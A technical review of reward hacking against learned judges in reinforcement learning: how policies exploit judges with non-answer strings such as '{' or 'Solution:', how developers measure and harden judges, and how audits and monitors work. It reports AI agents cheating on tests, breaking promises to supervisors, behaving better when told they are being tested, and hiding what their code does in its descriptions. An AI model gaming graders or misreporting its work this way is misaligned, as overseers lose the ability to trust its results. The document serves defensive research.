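Huang and colleagues' method of comparing the training reward with the oracle's would have revealed no problem here, since both scores were rising. People found the exploit by reading the responses.

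None of Liu and colleagues' judges had a reference answer. A judge that compared the refusal with a real essay, or with a known fact, would have been much more likely to reject it. But Su's run shows that a reference answer does not guarantee that the judge will reject a bad response.

### What a policy may learn beyond the task

A policy that learns to exploit a judge might do so only on the training tasks, or it might also behave differently elsewhere. It might, for example, learn to work out what a grader will reward and do that instead of what the user or developer wants. A July 2026 study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues), calls this reward-seeking. The study measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

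Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a grader usually rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore created a conflict. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, textbooks and papers. The first copy's documents described graders that reward a certain feature f, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed the two. Then

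grader gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second copy.

Suppose f is a particular way of writing loops in code. If the first copy uses it 80% of the time and the second 30% (both invented rates), the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that the task required it.

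| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when graders reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed graders reward. Across 14 coding tests, the average grader gap also tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities changed less.

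The graders in this study existed only in the documents. The experiment compares early and late versions from a single run, so it does not isolate the effect of training with a learned judge.

A second comparison used a copy of GPT-OSS-120B that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests for reward. That copy's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. OpenAI's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports a much smaller effect in a similar copy of Kimi K2.5.

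That account also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can learn a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, without learning what a grader is. The bulleted layouts in Su's run and the invented usage policies in Liu and colleagues' could be such habits, but neither study tested whether its trained model had learned anything about the judge.

Other experiments have found that models trained to cheat in some situations also misbehave in others. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes a model that was trained on examples of cheating that did little harm, and then cheated much more often on tasks where cheating did serious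 harm. Code written by a language model classified which responses were cheating, and human reviewers found that 88% of the scenarios that allowed cheating worked as intended.

#### Less cheating in the newest models

Tests of finished models in December 2026 look more encouraging. The security company Gray Swan ran agents through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. Cheating included tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives a rate of 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Neither report identifies who or what graded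 the runs.

These rates do not conflict with the o3 results. Gray Swan tested released models, while Højmark and colleagues studied versions that had received no safety training. Gray Swan's scenarios also involve agents that tamper or overstep, which is different from writing a wrong answer that a learned judge accepts.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably disclose these attempts.

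In November 2026, a researcher posting as peralice found average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark still in development (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). In one of the benchmark's environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line in the prompt said the environment was a test of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). These results came from a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, a low cheating rate in a test that a model recognises may understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

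The same post describes a wrong answer that persuaded a human reader. The benchmark's graders had marked some of Fable 5.2's attempts as cheating, and peralice at first thought the graders had a bug, because the model's descriptions of its solutions seemed honest. peralice then looked more closely and found that the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, by enough to hide what the code was doing.

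## Measuring the judge's errors before and during training

Developers can find some of these weaknesses before training by testing the judge on the kinds of responses a policy might use to exploit it. Others appear only after the policy has changed, so the checks have to continue during training.

### Why ordinary accuracy is not enough

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of responses from models that never trained against it. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) explain in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, that this is enough when a verifier only filters data or ranks finished models, because its errors tend to average out. But when the verifier supplies a reward, training pushes the model toward responses the verifier wrongly accepts, and even one rare kind of these can make the reward useless.

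Zhao and colleagues measured both accuracy and resistance to non-answers in the same judges, which date from 2024 and 2025. Accuracy is the score on VerifyBench, a set of ordinary responses with human-checked labels. The other columns show how often each judge accepted non-answers, tested with ten strings, such as a blank space or "Solution", on five datasets. They give the average rate and the highest rate for any single combination of string and dataset.

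| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary responses | Non-answers accepted, average | Non-answers accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier (1.5B) | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
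| Su and colleagues' 7B judge | 95.0% | 1.1% | 11.5% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o were almost equally accurate, but Qwen2.5-72B accepted non-answers more than four times as often.

Error rates also varied widely by type of question. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the non-answers on multi-subject exam questions and 28.2% on AIME problems. GPT-4o accepted the fewest on AIME (3.6%) and the most on grade-school arithmetic (21.5%). Developers should therefore test a judge on the questions they plan to train on.

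Arunkumar and colleagues used a measure that is closer to what a reward does in training. Take two responses of different true quality. The selection error is the probability that the judge scores the worse one higher, with a tie counting as half. When a judge that only accepts or rejects compares a correct response with a wrong one, this works out as

selection error = (1 − recall + false positive rate) / 2.

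A judge that accepts 95% of correct answers and 2% of ordinary wrong answers has a selection error of 3.5%. If it also accepts a certain one-word reply 70% of the time, its selection error against that reply is 37.5%. Testing the judge on a set that doesn't include that reply would reveal only the 3.5% error.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues calculated this selection error for their flawed checkers, using test explanations that ranged from faithful to padded to irrelevant. They also recorded whether each checker scored explanations too high or too low on average. The recall-only checker and the noisy one had similar selection errors (13.2% and 14.3%), but the recall-only checker scored explanations too high, and the policy learned to pad them. The noisy checker only weakened the training signal. Together with a short trial run, the two measurements predicted the kind of failure,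 but the amount of damage varied between replications.

### Choosing the probes

A probe set consists of responses that the judge ought to reject. Huang and colleagues built theirs from 471 mathematics problems and 13 kinds of bad answer, with one example of each kind per problem. Their list and the failures seen in training suggest including:

- blank responses and lone symbols such as "{"
- single words and openers, such as "True" or "Solution"
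- random characters
- claims that the answer is correct, with no answer
- off-topic responses, such as the policy's answer to a different question (leaving out pairs whose answers happen to match)
- real solutions cut off before the answer
- correct responses with one important fact changed.

A judge can be good at rejecting one kind of non-answer and bad at rejecting another. In Huang and colleagues' test, general-verifier accepted lone symbols 5.9% of the time and explanations of why an unstated answer was correct 28.5% of the time.

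Small changes in wording also affect the judge's error rate. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Solution:" 36.6% of the time and "The solution" 7.6%. Zhao and colleagues found these variants by searching about 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to strings that already worked.

Li and colleagues automated the search without a starting list. Their program gives the judge model a question and a cue for a solution, then collects likely continuations of up to seven tokens. It submits each one as the response and keeps those that the judge accepts. In 22 of 24 combinations of general-purpose judge and dataset, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that worked, though not always the same one. Trying more strings can only raise this percentage, and the program tried 936 on one combination. The median success rate for a single string was 30.3%.

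A policy might also add such a string to a wrong solution rather than replace the solution with it. When Li and colleagues tested this, the acceptance rate was at most 23% for Qwen and Gemma judges, 27.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 58.1% for Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge.

Evaluators should keep the results for each string separate, because an exploit that works on every question is more dangerous than many errors that each work on only one. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) isolates this effect with a checker that accepts one wrong answer for each of 64 prompts. It varies how many prompts share the same accepted wrong answer while keeping the false positive rate fixed. Hacking increased with that number in three training set-ups, at every learning rate where training converged. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model, which supports the idea that exploits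 spread through shared weights.

### Size, reasoning and voting

A larger judge is not always harder to fool. Of the Qwen2.5 models in Zhao and colleagues' tests, the 0.5B model was the hardest to fool, but it agreed with people little more often than chance (a kappa of 0.10). The 32B and 72B models were easier to fool than the 14B one, although all three had a kappa of 0.88. Specialised training can also make a judge easier to fool. On Huang and colleagues' probes, a 72B Qwen model trained for mathematics accepted 12.0% of the bad answers, compared with 1.2% for the general 72B model.

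Reasoning and voting reduced errors for some judges and increased them for others. The table shows the share of non-answers each judge accepted when it gave a verdict directly, and when it reasoned first and Zhao and colleagues took the majority of five verdicts.

| Judge | Exam questions, direct | Exam questions, reasoning and vote | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, reasoning and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
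| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 5.3% | 87.6% | 95.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 34.6% | 12.8% | 87.6% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2% | 43.4% | 83.4% | 96.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0% | 30.8% | 79.1% | 77.9% |

The average over all five datasets fell from 66.8% to 50.9% for Qwen2.5-72B and rose from 12.6% to 40.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment changed reasoning and voting together, so it can't separate their effects.

Majority voting makes an error rarer if the judge makes it less than half the time, and more common if the judge makes it more than half the time. For example, if each verdict independently has a 30% chance of wrongly accepting a string, a majority of five accepts it 16% of the time. If the chance is 70%, the majority accepts it 84% of the time. If the judge gives nearly the same verdict every time, voting changes almost nothing.

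### Judges from 2026

Newer judges can be very accurate, but their accuracy may depend on the prompt. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares several models on about 250 items. GPT-5.5 scored 100% with a base prompt and 98.0% with a long one. Gemini 3.7 Flash improved from 94.8% to 98.0% with the long prompt, but DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 99.6% to 82.3%. A developer who changes the prompt should therefore retest the judge.

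The results for Qwen2.5-72B show that this kind of accuracy doesn't measure how a judge treats non-answers. In Lyu and colleagues' probes, one 2026 Qwen model accepted "{" on most problems while another never did.

Rubric judges also vary widely in how often they give undeserved credit. On responses from an untrained 7B policy, Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-5 did so on 4.4% of medical criteria, GPT-OSS-20B on 5.0% and Qwen3-30B on 37.1%. These are shares of all criteria, so the false positive rates, which count only the criteria a response didn't meet, are higher. Qwen3-30B is the judge that Li and colleagues' small policy learned to exploit.

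### Why two studies disagree about Qwen2.5-72B

Qwen2.5-72B accepted two-thirds of the non-answers in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but Huang and colleagues found that it rarely accepted them. In their tests, it accepted 10.0% of texts imitating a system message and at most 2% of every other kind of probe, including 0.4% of lone symbols. The prompts in the two papers' appendices differ in several ways.

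| | Zhao and colleagues, standard prompt | Zhao and colleagues, question removed | Huang and colleagues, untrained judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the question | Yes | No | No |
| Label on the response | "Solution Process" | "Solution Process" | "Extracted Answer" |
| Reason given for rejecting | Unclear, incomplete or ambiguous | Unclear, incomplete or ambiguous | Nonsensical |
| Bad answers accepted in mathematics | 54–88% | 0–3% | 1.2% |

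Whether the judge's prompt includes the question can explain most of the disagreement. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question and kept the rest of the prompt almost unchanged, their result for mathematics came close to Huang and colleagues'. The choice of strings is a less likely cause, because both studies included a comma, which Qwen2.5-72B accepted on 77.3% of MATH problems when the prompt included the question. Other differences in wording could have contributed, though. Leaving out the question also doesn't protect every judge.

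Huang and colleagues' 1.5B judge accepted 12.3% of the probes before fine-tuning and 18.8% after. Fine-tuning may not have caused the whole increase, because the prompts included the question for trained judges but not for untrained ones.

Averaging over test strings can hide a judge's serious weakness to one of them. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B accepted 8.3% of answers that were a single symbol. With the same prompt, Lyu and colleagues found a 69% acceptance rate for "{" alone. Huang and colleagues drew one of at least six symbols for each problem, so a 69% rate for "{" would add no more than about 12 points to their average. The two results are therefore roughly compatible.

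### What a clean test proves

Suppose a judge rejects a string on all of 1,000 randomly chosen questions. Its true acceptance rate for that string could still be above zero. If the rate were r, the chance of seeing no acceptances would be (1 − r)^1,000, which falls to about 5% when r is 0.3%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions.

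The limit applies only to the kind of response tested. If the 1,000 probes consist of ten strings, each tried on 100 questions, the limit for each string is about 3%, not 0.3%. The test also gives no information about strings other than those ten.

When a judge accepts some probes, its acceptance rate should be reported with a confidence interval. Qwen2.5-72B's 0.4% rate comes from two acceptances in 471 probes, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 1.5%.

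A judge can do well on a static test and still be exploited during training. In Li and colleagues' static test, general-verifier accepted fewer than 4% of responses on every dataset, even when a question counted as a failure if any string worked. Yet all five training runs that used it as the judge collapsed. The policy exploited it by writing unfinished solutions, which the test did not include. Li and colleagues also tried strings that imitated parts of the judge's prompt, and these fooled general-verifier on 32% of MATH problems.

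The two groups' static results for general-verifier also conflict. Li and colleagues report that it accepted almost none of Zhao and colleagues' ten strings, but Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted "Thought process:" on 87.0% of AIME problems. This may be because Li and colleagues read the verdict from the judge's first token, whereas general-verifier normally reasons before giving one. Developers should run the probes with the same prompt, settings and method of reading the verdict that they will use in training.

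### Comparing the reward with an oracle

Once training begins, a developer can have an oracle score a sample of the policy's responses at every checkpoint, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o. If the judge and the oracle score the same responses, and the oracle is right, then

gap = training reward − oracle reward = share wrongly accepted − share wrongly rejected.

In Huang and colleagues' run with xVerify as the judge, the gap stayed below 0.004 for 550 steps, compared with about 0.2 in their hacked run on WebInstruct-Verified.

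Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out. If the judge wrongly accepts 60 of 1,000 responses and wrongly rejects another 60, the gap is zero, so plotting the two shares separately is safer. Sampling also adds noise to the gap. If the judge and the oracle disagree on 5% of 1,000 responses, its standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so a one-point change could easily be chance, but a five-point change almost certainly is not.

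Wan and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the reward's improvement a panel of other judges confirms:

confirmed share = panel's gain / training judge's gain.

If the training reward rises from 0.40 to 0.70 while the panel's score rises from 0.38 to 0.44, then 0.06 / 0.30, or 20%, of the gain also appears in the panel's score. A negative ratio means the panel's score fell as the reward rose. The ratio is unreliable when the reward's gain is small, so Wan and colleagues recommend also reporting both gains.

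A panel of large models is expensive to run at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a cheaper signal for rubric-based training. The policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts while the rubric is in its prompt. A program then calculates how likely the policy would have been to write the same responses without the rubric:

Δ = average of [ log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt and rubric) ],

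where each log-probability is an average per token. Δ is normally negative and rises towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

In each of four runs, Δ closely followed the oracle's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it. With the weak judge, Δ peaked in the middle of training, while the judge's reward kept rising until the end or close to it. The developers could therefore have used Δ to decide when to stop. But Δ uses no outside information about correctness, so Moya and colleagues' proof that no one can reliably detect hacks from training records alone still applies.

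### Warning signs in the training record

Other signals take almost no compute to track at every step. Response length and KL divergence would each have revealed the collapse that Zhao and colleagues reported, and a sudden jump in reward would have revealed the one that Huang and colleagues reported. A program can also count identical responses to different questions, which are a particularly clear warning sign because two questions rarely have the same full solution.

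These signs are most useful for detecting a collapse. In Arunkumar and colleagues' hacked runs, the word count stayed normal while the policy padded its explanations with irrelevant features. The exploit was visible in the number of cited features, which moved outside the range of the other runs within the first third of training. Developers should therefore also track things that their judge rewards or fails to penalize, such as headings, citations and the number of factual claims.

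### Reading accepted responses

People should also read a random sample of the responses that the judge accepted. If a share h of these are hacks, the chance that n audits include at least one is

1 − (1 − h)^n.

With h = 5% and n = 59, this is 1 − 0.95^59, or 95%. Smaller shares need many more audits.

| Hacked share of accepted responses | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
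| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The sample should come from accepted responses only. If the judge accepts 40% of responses and 5% of those are hacks, only 2% of all responses are hacks, so a sample of all responses would need 149 audits instead of 59.

These numbers also assume that the reader recognises every hack. A reader who recognises only 70% of them needs 85 audits to have the same chance of catching a 5% share. Finding one hack doesn't show how common hacks are, so the next step after finding one is to audit a larger sample.

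Besides a random sample, developers can check a second sample of suspicious cases, such as unusually short or long responses, repeated text, and accepted answers to questions that the policy rarely solves, where an exploit would raise the reward most. The second sample can help developers find exploits sooner, but only the random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how common they are.

### When the oracle makes the same mistakes

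An oracle can miss a hack because it has the same weakness as the training judge. On ordinary responses, Huang and colleagues' oracle, GPT-4o, agreed closely with people (a kappa of 0.93). But in Zhao and colleagues' tests, the same model accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." on 53.6% of GSM8K questions. Suppose half of a policy's responses consist of that sentence and the training judge accepts them all. If GPT-4o is the oracle and accepts 53.6% of them, these responses would add 23 points to the gap, instead of the 50 they would add if the oracle rejected them all.

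The risk is probably greater when the judge learned to imitate the oracle's reasoning, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment with the invented usage policies.

Running the probe set on the oracle before training can reveal some shared weaknesses. Choosing an oracle from a different model family and giving it different information, such as the reference answer or web search results, also helps. A panel is safer than one model, but Mahmoud and colleagues found that weak and strong judges made the same kinds of error in similar proportions, so three models from different companies may still miss the same hack.

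Catching some errors requires a check that doesn't rely on a language model. A drug dose can be checked against a trusted reference, a legal citation against a database, and a calculation by running it. Jinyan Su exposed the formatting exploit with a simple text search for the reference answers. When no such check exists, as with a new proof, an expert has to check the argument.

Human checks are especially important when scores from the judge and the oracle both rise but scores on an independent benchmark don't, or when the policy's style changes abruptly. To catch false descriptions of code like those that peralice found, an auditor has to compare them with the code rather than just read them.

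### What to do when the gap opens

The first step is to stop updating the policy and save its recent responses. Auditors can then read the responses on which the judge and the oracle disagree and look for a pattern. If the judge is right in most of them, the oracle is the problem and training can resume.

If the policy has learned an exploit, the developer should roll back to a checkpoint from before the exploit began to spread. The spread may have begun well before the gap became visible, since a rare exploit barely affects the average reward. Searching saved responses for the exploit gives a better estimate of when it started.

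Continuing to train a collapsed policy is risky even with a better judge, because a group of empty responses that the judge rejects gives GRPO no training signal.

The next step is to repair the judge and rerun every old probe, along with new ones based on the exploit. The developer should also measure recall on ordinary correct responses, because a judge that rejects nearly everything would pass the probes. Li and colleagues tested a repaired judge in new training runs rather than after a rollback, so their results don't show how well a policy recovers partway through training.

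Rescoring each checkpoint's saved responses with the repaired judge and the oracle shows how much of the earlier improvement was real. If the old judge also graded the benchmarks, those scores need replacing too.

The number of errors a repair removes is not enough to predict its effect. In *Wrong the Same Way*, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. The link between hacking and shared wrong answers suggests that developers should first fix the exploits that work on the most questions.

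## Making the judge harder to exploit

The most direct fix is to retrain the judge on the kinds of responses that fool it, labelled as wrong. Other fixes change the judge's design, bring in correct labels from outside, or limit what the policy can gain from an exploit. Researchers have tested only some of these fixes while training a policy, and most can make the policy lose some rewards for correct answers.

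### Training the judge on non-answers

Zhao and colleagues added new examples to the 160,000 that Su and colleagues had used to train their 7B judge. They picked 20,000 of the originals at random, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each question, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical first sentence says that the task is to find the mode, median and average of some donations, without solving it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, checked that none matched the ten strings in their test, and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples to produce what they call Master-RMs.

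| Judge | Non-answers accepted, average | Non-answers accepted, worst case | VerifyBench accuracy | Accuracy on its harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 80.2% |
| Su and colleagues' 7B judge | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% | 86.8% |

Training on ordinary verdicts alone cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, and adding truncated responses as non-answers removed most of the rest. The accuracy figures don't separate rejected correct answers from other errors, but a judge that had become much too strict would have scored worse. All of these tests used fixed responses, so they don't measure how well a Master-RM resists exploitation when a policy trains against it.

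Li and colleagues tested Master-RM-7B on other strings, found by automated search. At least one of these strings worked on 9.6% of MATH questions, compared with 10.8% for Su and colleagues' judge, which was not trained on the truncated responses. Training on those responses protected Master-RM-7B well against openers and similar strings, but hardly at all against the strings found by search.

#### Hardened judges in training runs

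Li and colleagues then used their search results to build 10,000 training examples for each judge. Half were correct answers written in untidy ways, and the other half were a mix of the strings they had found, plausible solutions containing those strings, and realistic wrong answers. They trained Qwen3-30B on this data for one pass, adjusting only a small set of added weights. Before training, at least one string from model families left out of the training data worked on 98.3% of questions. After training, this fell to 0.4%.

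This is also the remedy with the best evidence from reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues repeated their MATH runs with the hardened judge.

| Ten runs on MATH | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 | 0 |
| Mean wrong acceptances per run | 655 | 42 |
| Average precision | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Correct responses during training | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| Average response length at the end | 34 words | 85 words |

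On GSM8K, none of the ten runs with the hardened judge collapsed, compared with three before, and the median number of wrong acceptances fell from 86 to 17. Across both datasets, the hardened judge wrongly accepted 74 empty responses, down from 11,594. Hardening therefore seems to have protected the judge against more than the particular strings in the training data.

Even with no collapses in twenty runs, the true collapse rate could be as high as about 14%. The policy was also very small, and a stronger one might find exploits that this one could not.

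Hardening the judge may make it reject more correct answers, but it is unclear how many. The hardened judge accepted 99.9% of correct answers in a fixed test, but those answers resembled the ones it had trained on. The policy's improvement during training is better evidence, because the policy would be unlikely to answer more questions correctly if the judge were rejecting many good responses.

#### Which failures to include

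For Omni-Judge, a specialised mathematics judge, the choice of strings mattered more than their number. Li and colleagues sorted the strings into nine types by surface form and tried several selections. The false positive rate here is the share of questions on which the judge marked at least one unseen string correct.

| Strings used in training | False positive rate | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
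| None | 30.4% | 100% |
| 5, one from each of five types | 1.3% | 83.5% |
| 10, covering all nine types | 4.0% | 100% |
| 20, spread across types | 12.5% | 100% |
| 50, mostly from two types | 99.9% | 100% |
| The 10 that worked on the most questions | 98.2% | 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues' 10 test strings | 15.0% | 100% |

The narrowest selection produced a judge that rejected one correct answer in six. Two other selections left the judge far easier to fool than it was without any repair, so a developer who adds every known failure to the training data could make the problem worse. But Li and colleagues trained each version only once, and on a Qwen-based judge the number of strings made almost no difference. They also couldn't confirm the pattern in reinforcement learning, because the policy never learned to exploit even the unrepaired Omni-Judge.

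### Using a judge that gives only a verdict

Another remedy is to choose a judge that is hard to exploit. Huang and colleagues trained their 7B policy on DeepScaleR again, this time with the 3B version of xVerify, a direct judge. The gap between its reward and GPT-4o's stayed below 0.004 and didn't grow. The policy's score on the 2024 AIME rose steadily to 21.7% in the final steps. The best checkpoints from their other runs reached 15.3% with the matching rule alone, 18.4% with general-verifier and 20.4% with the untrained reasoning judge.

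Lyu and colleagues gave the 0.5B version of xVerify a harsher test. They fine-tuned their starting policies on data in which about a quarter of the examples were non-answers, so the policies could already produce 14 kinds of exploit. None of those exploits spread in six runs against xVerify, but at least one spread in seven of the 18 matching runs against three other judges.

Huang and colleagues offer two explanations. A misleading response can steer the text that a reasoning judge writes before its verdict. Training a judge to choose between two verdicts may also teach it to ignore a response's style. But giving direct verdicts is not enough to protect a judge. Qwen2.5-72B gave direct verdicts when it accepted two-thirds of Zhao and colleagues' non-answers, and policies learned to exploit Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges. xVerify and the judge from Su and colleagues also give direct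 verdicts, but both were trained on tens of thousands of labelled comparisons with a reference answer. The combination of direct verdicts and this training may protect them.

Nobody has yet seen a policy exploit xVerify, and it misses only slightly more correct answers than general-verifier when a matching rule checks answers first. On DeepScaleR, the rule accepts 93.5% of correct answers. Of the correct answers it rejected, xVerify recognised 65% and general-verifier 80%. The combined recall is therefore about 97.7% with xVerify and 98.7% with general-verifier.

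The case for judges that reason is strongest for difficult comparisons and for answers with no reference, where xVerify is weakest. ByteDance's reasoning judge made far fewer errors on difficult comparisons than its direct counterpart. A judge with no reference answer has to find the flaw in an argument, which it can't do with a quick comparison. The evidence favours a trained direct judge for short answers with a reference, but developers will probably need a reasoning judge for proofs and essays, and will have to protect it from exploitation in other ways.

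### Updating the judge during training

Fixing the judge before training covers only the exploits that somebody has thought of. The alternative is to keep collecting the policy's responses during training, label the ones the judge got wrong, and retrain the judge on them. The idea goes back to prover-verifier games, in which one model writes solutions, some deliberately wrong but convincing, and a second model learns to tell which are correct.

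Two systems described earlier work roughly this way. DeepSeek-AI retrained its proof judge on proofs from successive policies but didn't report a comparison with a frozen judge. Wu and colleagues made that comparison for their fact-checking critic and found that a policy trained against a frozen critic kept its accuracy up partly by writing less.

A judge that labels its own training data will repeat its errors, so the new labels need to come from an oracle, an outside source or a person. Li and colleagues hardened each judge once and did not test repeated hardening.

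A developer can also add to the judge's instructions without retraining it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses a judge that checks responses against a growing list of penalties, each for one kind of hack. A language model compares every proposed penalty with the existing ones and drops any that overlap, because two penalties for the same behaviour would punish it twice.

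#### Which flaw to repair first

Lyu and colleagues found a way to predict which flaw a policy will exploit. For each kind of non-answer, they calculated

exposure = responses per step × share of responses that use the exploit × share of those that the judge accepts.

Exposure is the expected number of false rewards per step from an exploit at the start of training. Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step. Exploit A appears in 2% of them and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so its exposure is 3.1. Exploit B appears in only 0.2%, and the judge accepts it 95% of the time, so its exposure is 0.5. A is the more urgent problem, even though a test of the judge alone would rank B first.

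At least one exploit spread in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploit to spread had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. No exploit with an exposure below 1.9 spread within 300 steps. A longer run would give rarer exploits more time to spread, since those that did spread had already been rewarded between 234 and 804 times.

They then simulated patches by repeating four runs with a rule that blocked one exploit. In two runs, they blocked the exploit that the judge accepted most often, and the policy still exploited the same flaw as before. In the other two, they blocked the exploit the policy had originally settled on, and it switched to a different one, delayed by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. These policies already knew many exploits, so an ordinary policy would probably take longer to find a replacement.

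The ranking of exploits also changes during training. In three of four runs that began with two known exploits, the second overtook the first by step 300. A developer who measures exposure only once will miss this, because the exploit that takes over tends to be the one the judge accepts more often, even if it was rare at the start.

### Correcting training with audited labels

Developers can also leave the judge as it is and correct the policy's updates. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone isn't enough to distinguish correct responses from hacks, so their method also audits some of the accepted responses to check whether they are correct.

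The simplest correction would push the policy away from the hacks that the audits found. But correct responses and hacks share the same weights, so this can also make correct responses less likely. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the push that would work against the reward. Let g be the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and h the direction in which audited hacks become more likely. The corrected update is

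g − λ × (the part of h at right angles to g),

where λ sets the strength of the correction.

This example uses invented numbers and assumes the audits catch every hack. The policy has only two weights, with g = (1, 0) and h = (0.6, 0.8), so the part of h at right angles to g is (0, 0.8). The table shows how fast each probability changes when λ is 2.

| Update | Hacks | Correct responses | All accepted responses |
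|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | +0.60 | +0.40 | +1.00 |
| Push away from hacks | −1.40 | +1.20 | −0.20 |
| Projected correction | −0.68 | +1.68 | +1.00 |

With the projected correction, acceptance rises exactly as fast as it would have without it, so every hack that the correction removes becomes a correct response. This depends on λ being large enough. Hacks become less likely only if

λ × (length of the right-angled part of h)² > h · g,

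which here means that λ must be above 0.6 / 0.64, or about 0.94. With a weaker correction, hacks would still increase, only more slowly.

The guarantee also assumes that the judge never rejects a correct response, that the updates are exact, and that the audits cover every hack the policy might write. If the judge rejects some correct responses, total correctness can fall even while hacks are disappearing.

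Auditing only some of the accepted responses was enough in one small experiment. Moya and colleagues returned to their digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO had left only 2.2% of responses correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when they audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

A program could label every response in that task, but auditing would take far more work in tasks where no program can. If a policy writes 8,192 responses per step and the judge accepts 40% of them, auditing a quarter of those means about 820 labels per step. People couldn't keep up, so most of the labels would have to come from a stronger model, which may share some of the judge's weaknesses. Nobody has yet tested the correction against an ordinary learned judge.

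### Penalising suspected hacks

Another approach is to add a monitor that looks for hacking in responses that have already earned a reward. Most of the evidence comes from coding, where programs can check whether an answer is correct.

In *Steering RL Training*, a 4B model could earn rewards by overwriting the function that tested its code. Without intervention, the trained model did this 79% of the time. The researchers used a monitor to flag responses and compared a penalty, which subtracts reward from flagged responses, with screening, which drops them from the update.

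With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0%, and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Screening did slightly worse because the policy kept a habit of solving the problem and also overwriting the tests. Those responses were correct, so they stayed in the update. With less accurate monitors, the penalty's advantage over screening in preventing hacking grew, but so did the extra harm it did to the model's coding, because a correct solution that the monitor flags by mistake loses its reward.

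A monitor's accuracy did not predict how much it reduced hacking. Penalties from an artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time left hacking at 15% on average, and one run learned the exploit. Penalties from a monitor that read the model's internal activity reduced hacking to 0%, even though that monitor was right only 80% of the time. The artificial monitor's mistakes were random. The other monitor may have been picking up early signs of hacking, although the researchers didn't establish this.

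*hacktrace* (2026) tested a learned monitor of code generation, using

reward = 1 if the code passes the visible tests, otherwise 0, minus λ × the monitor's score.

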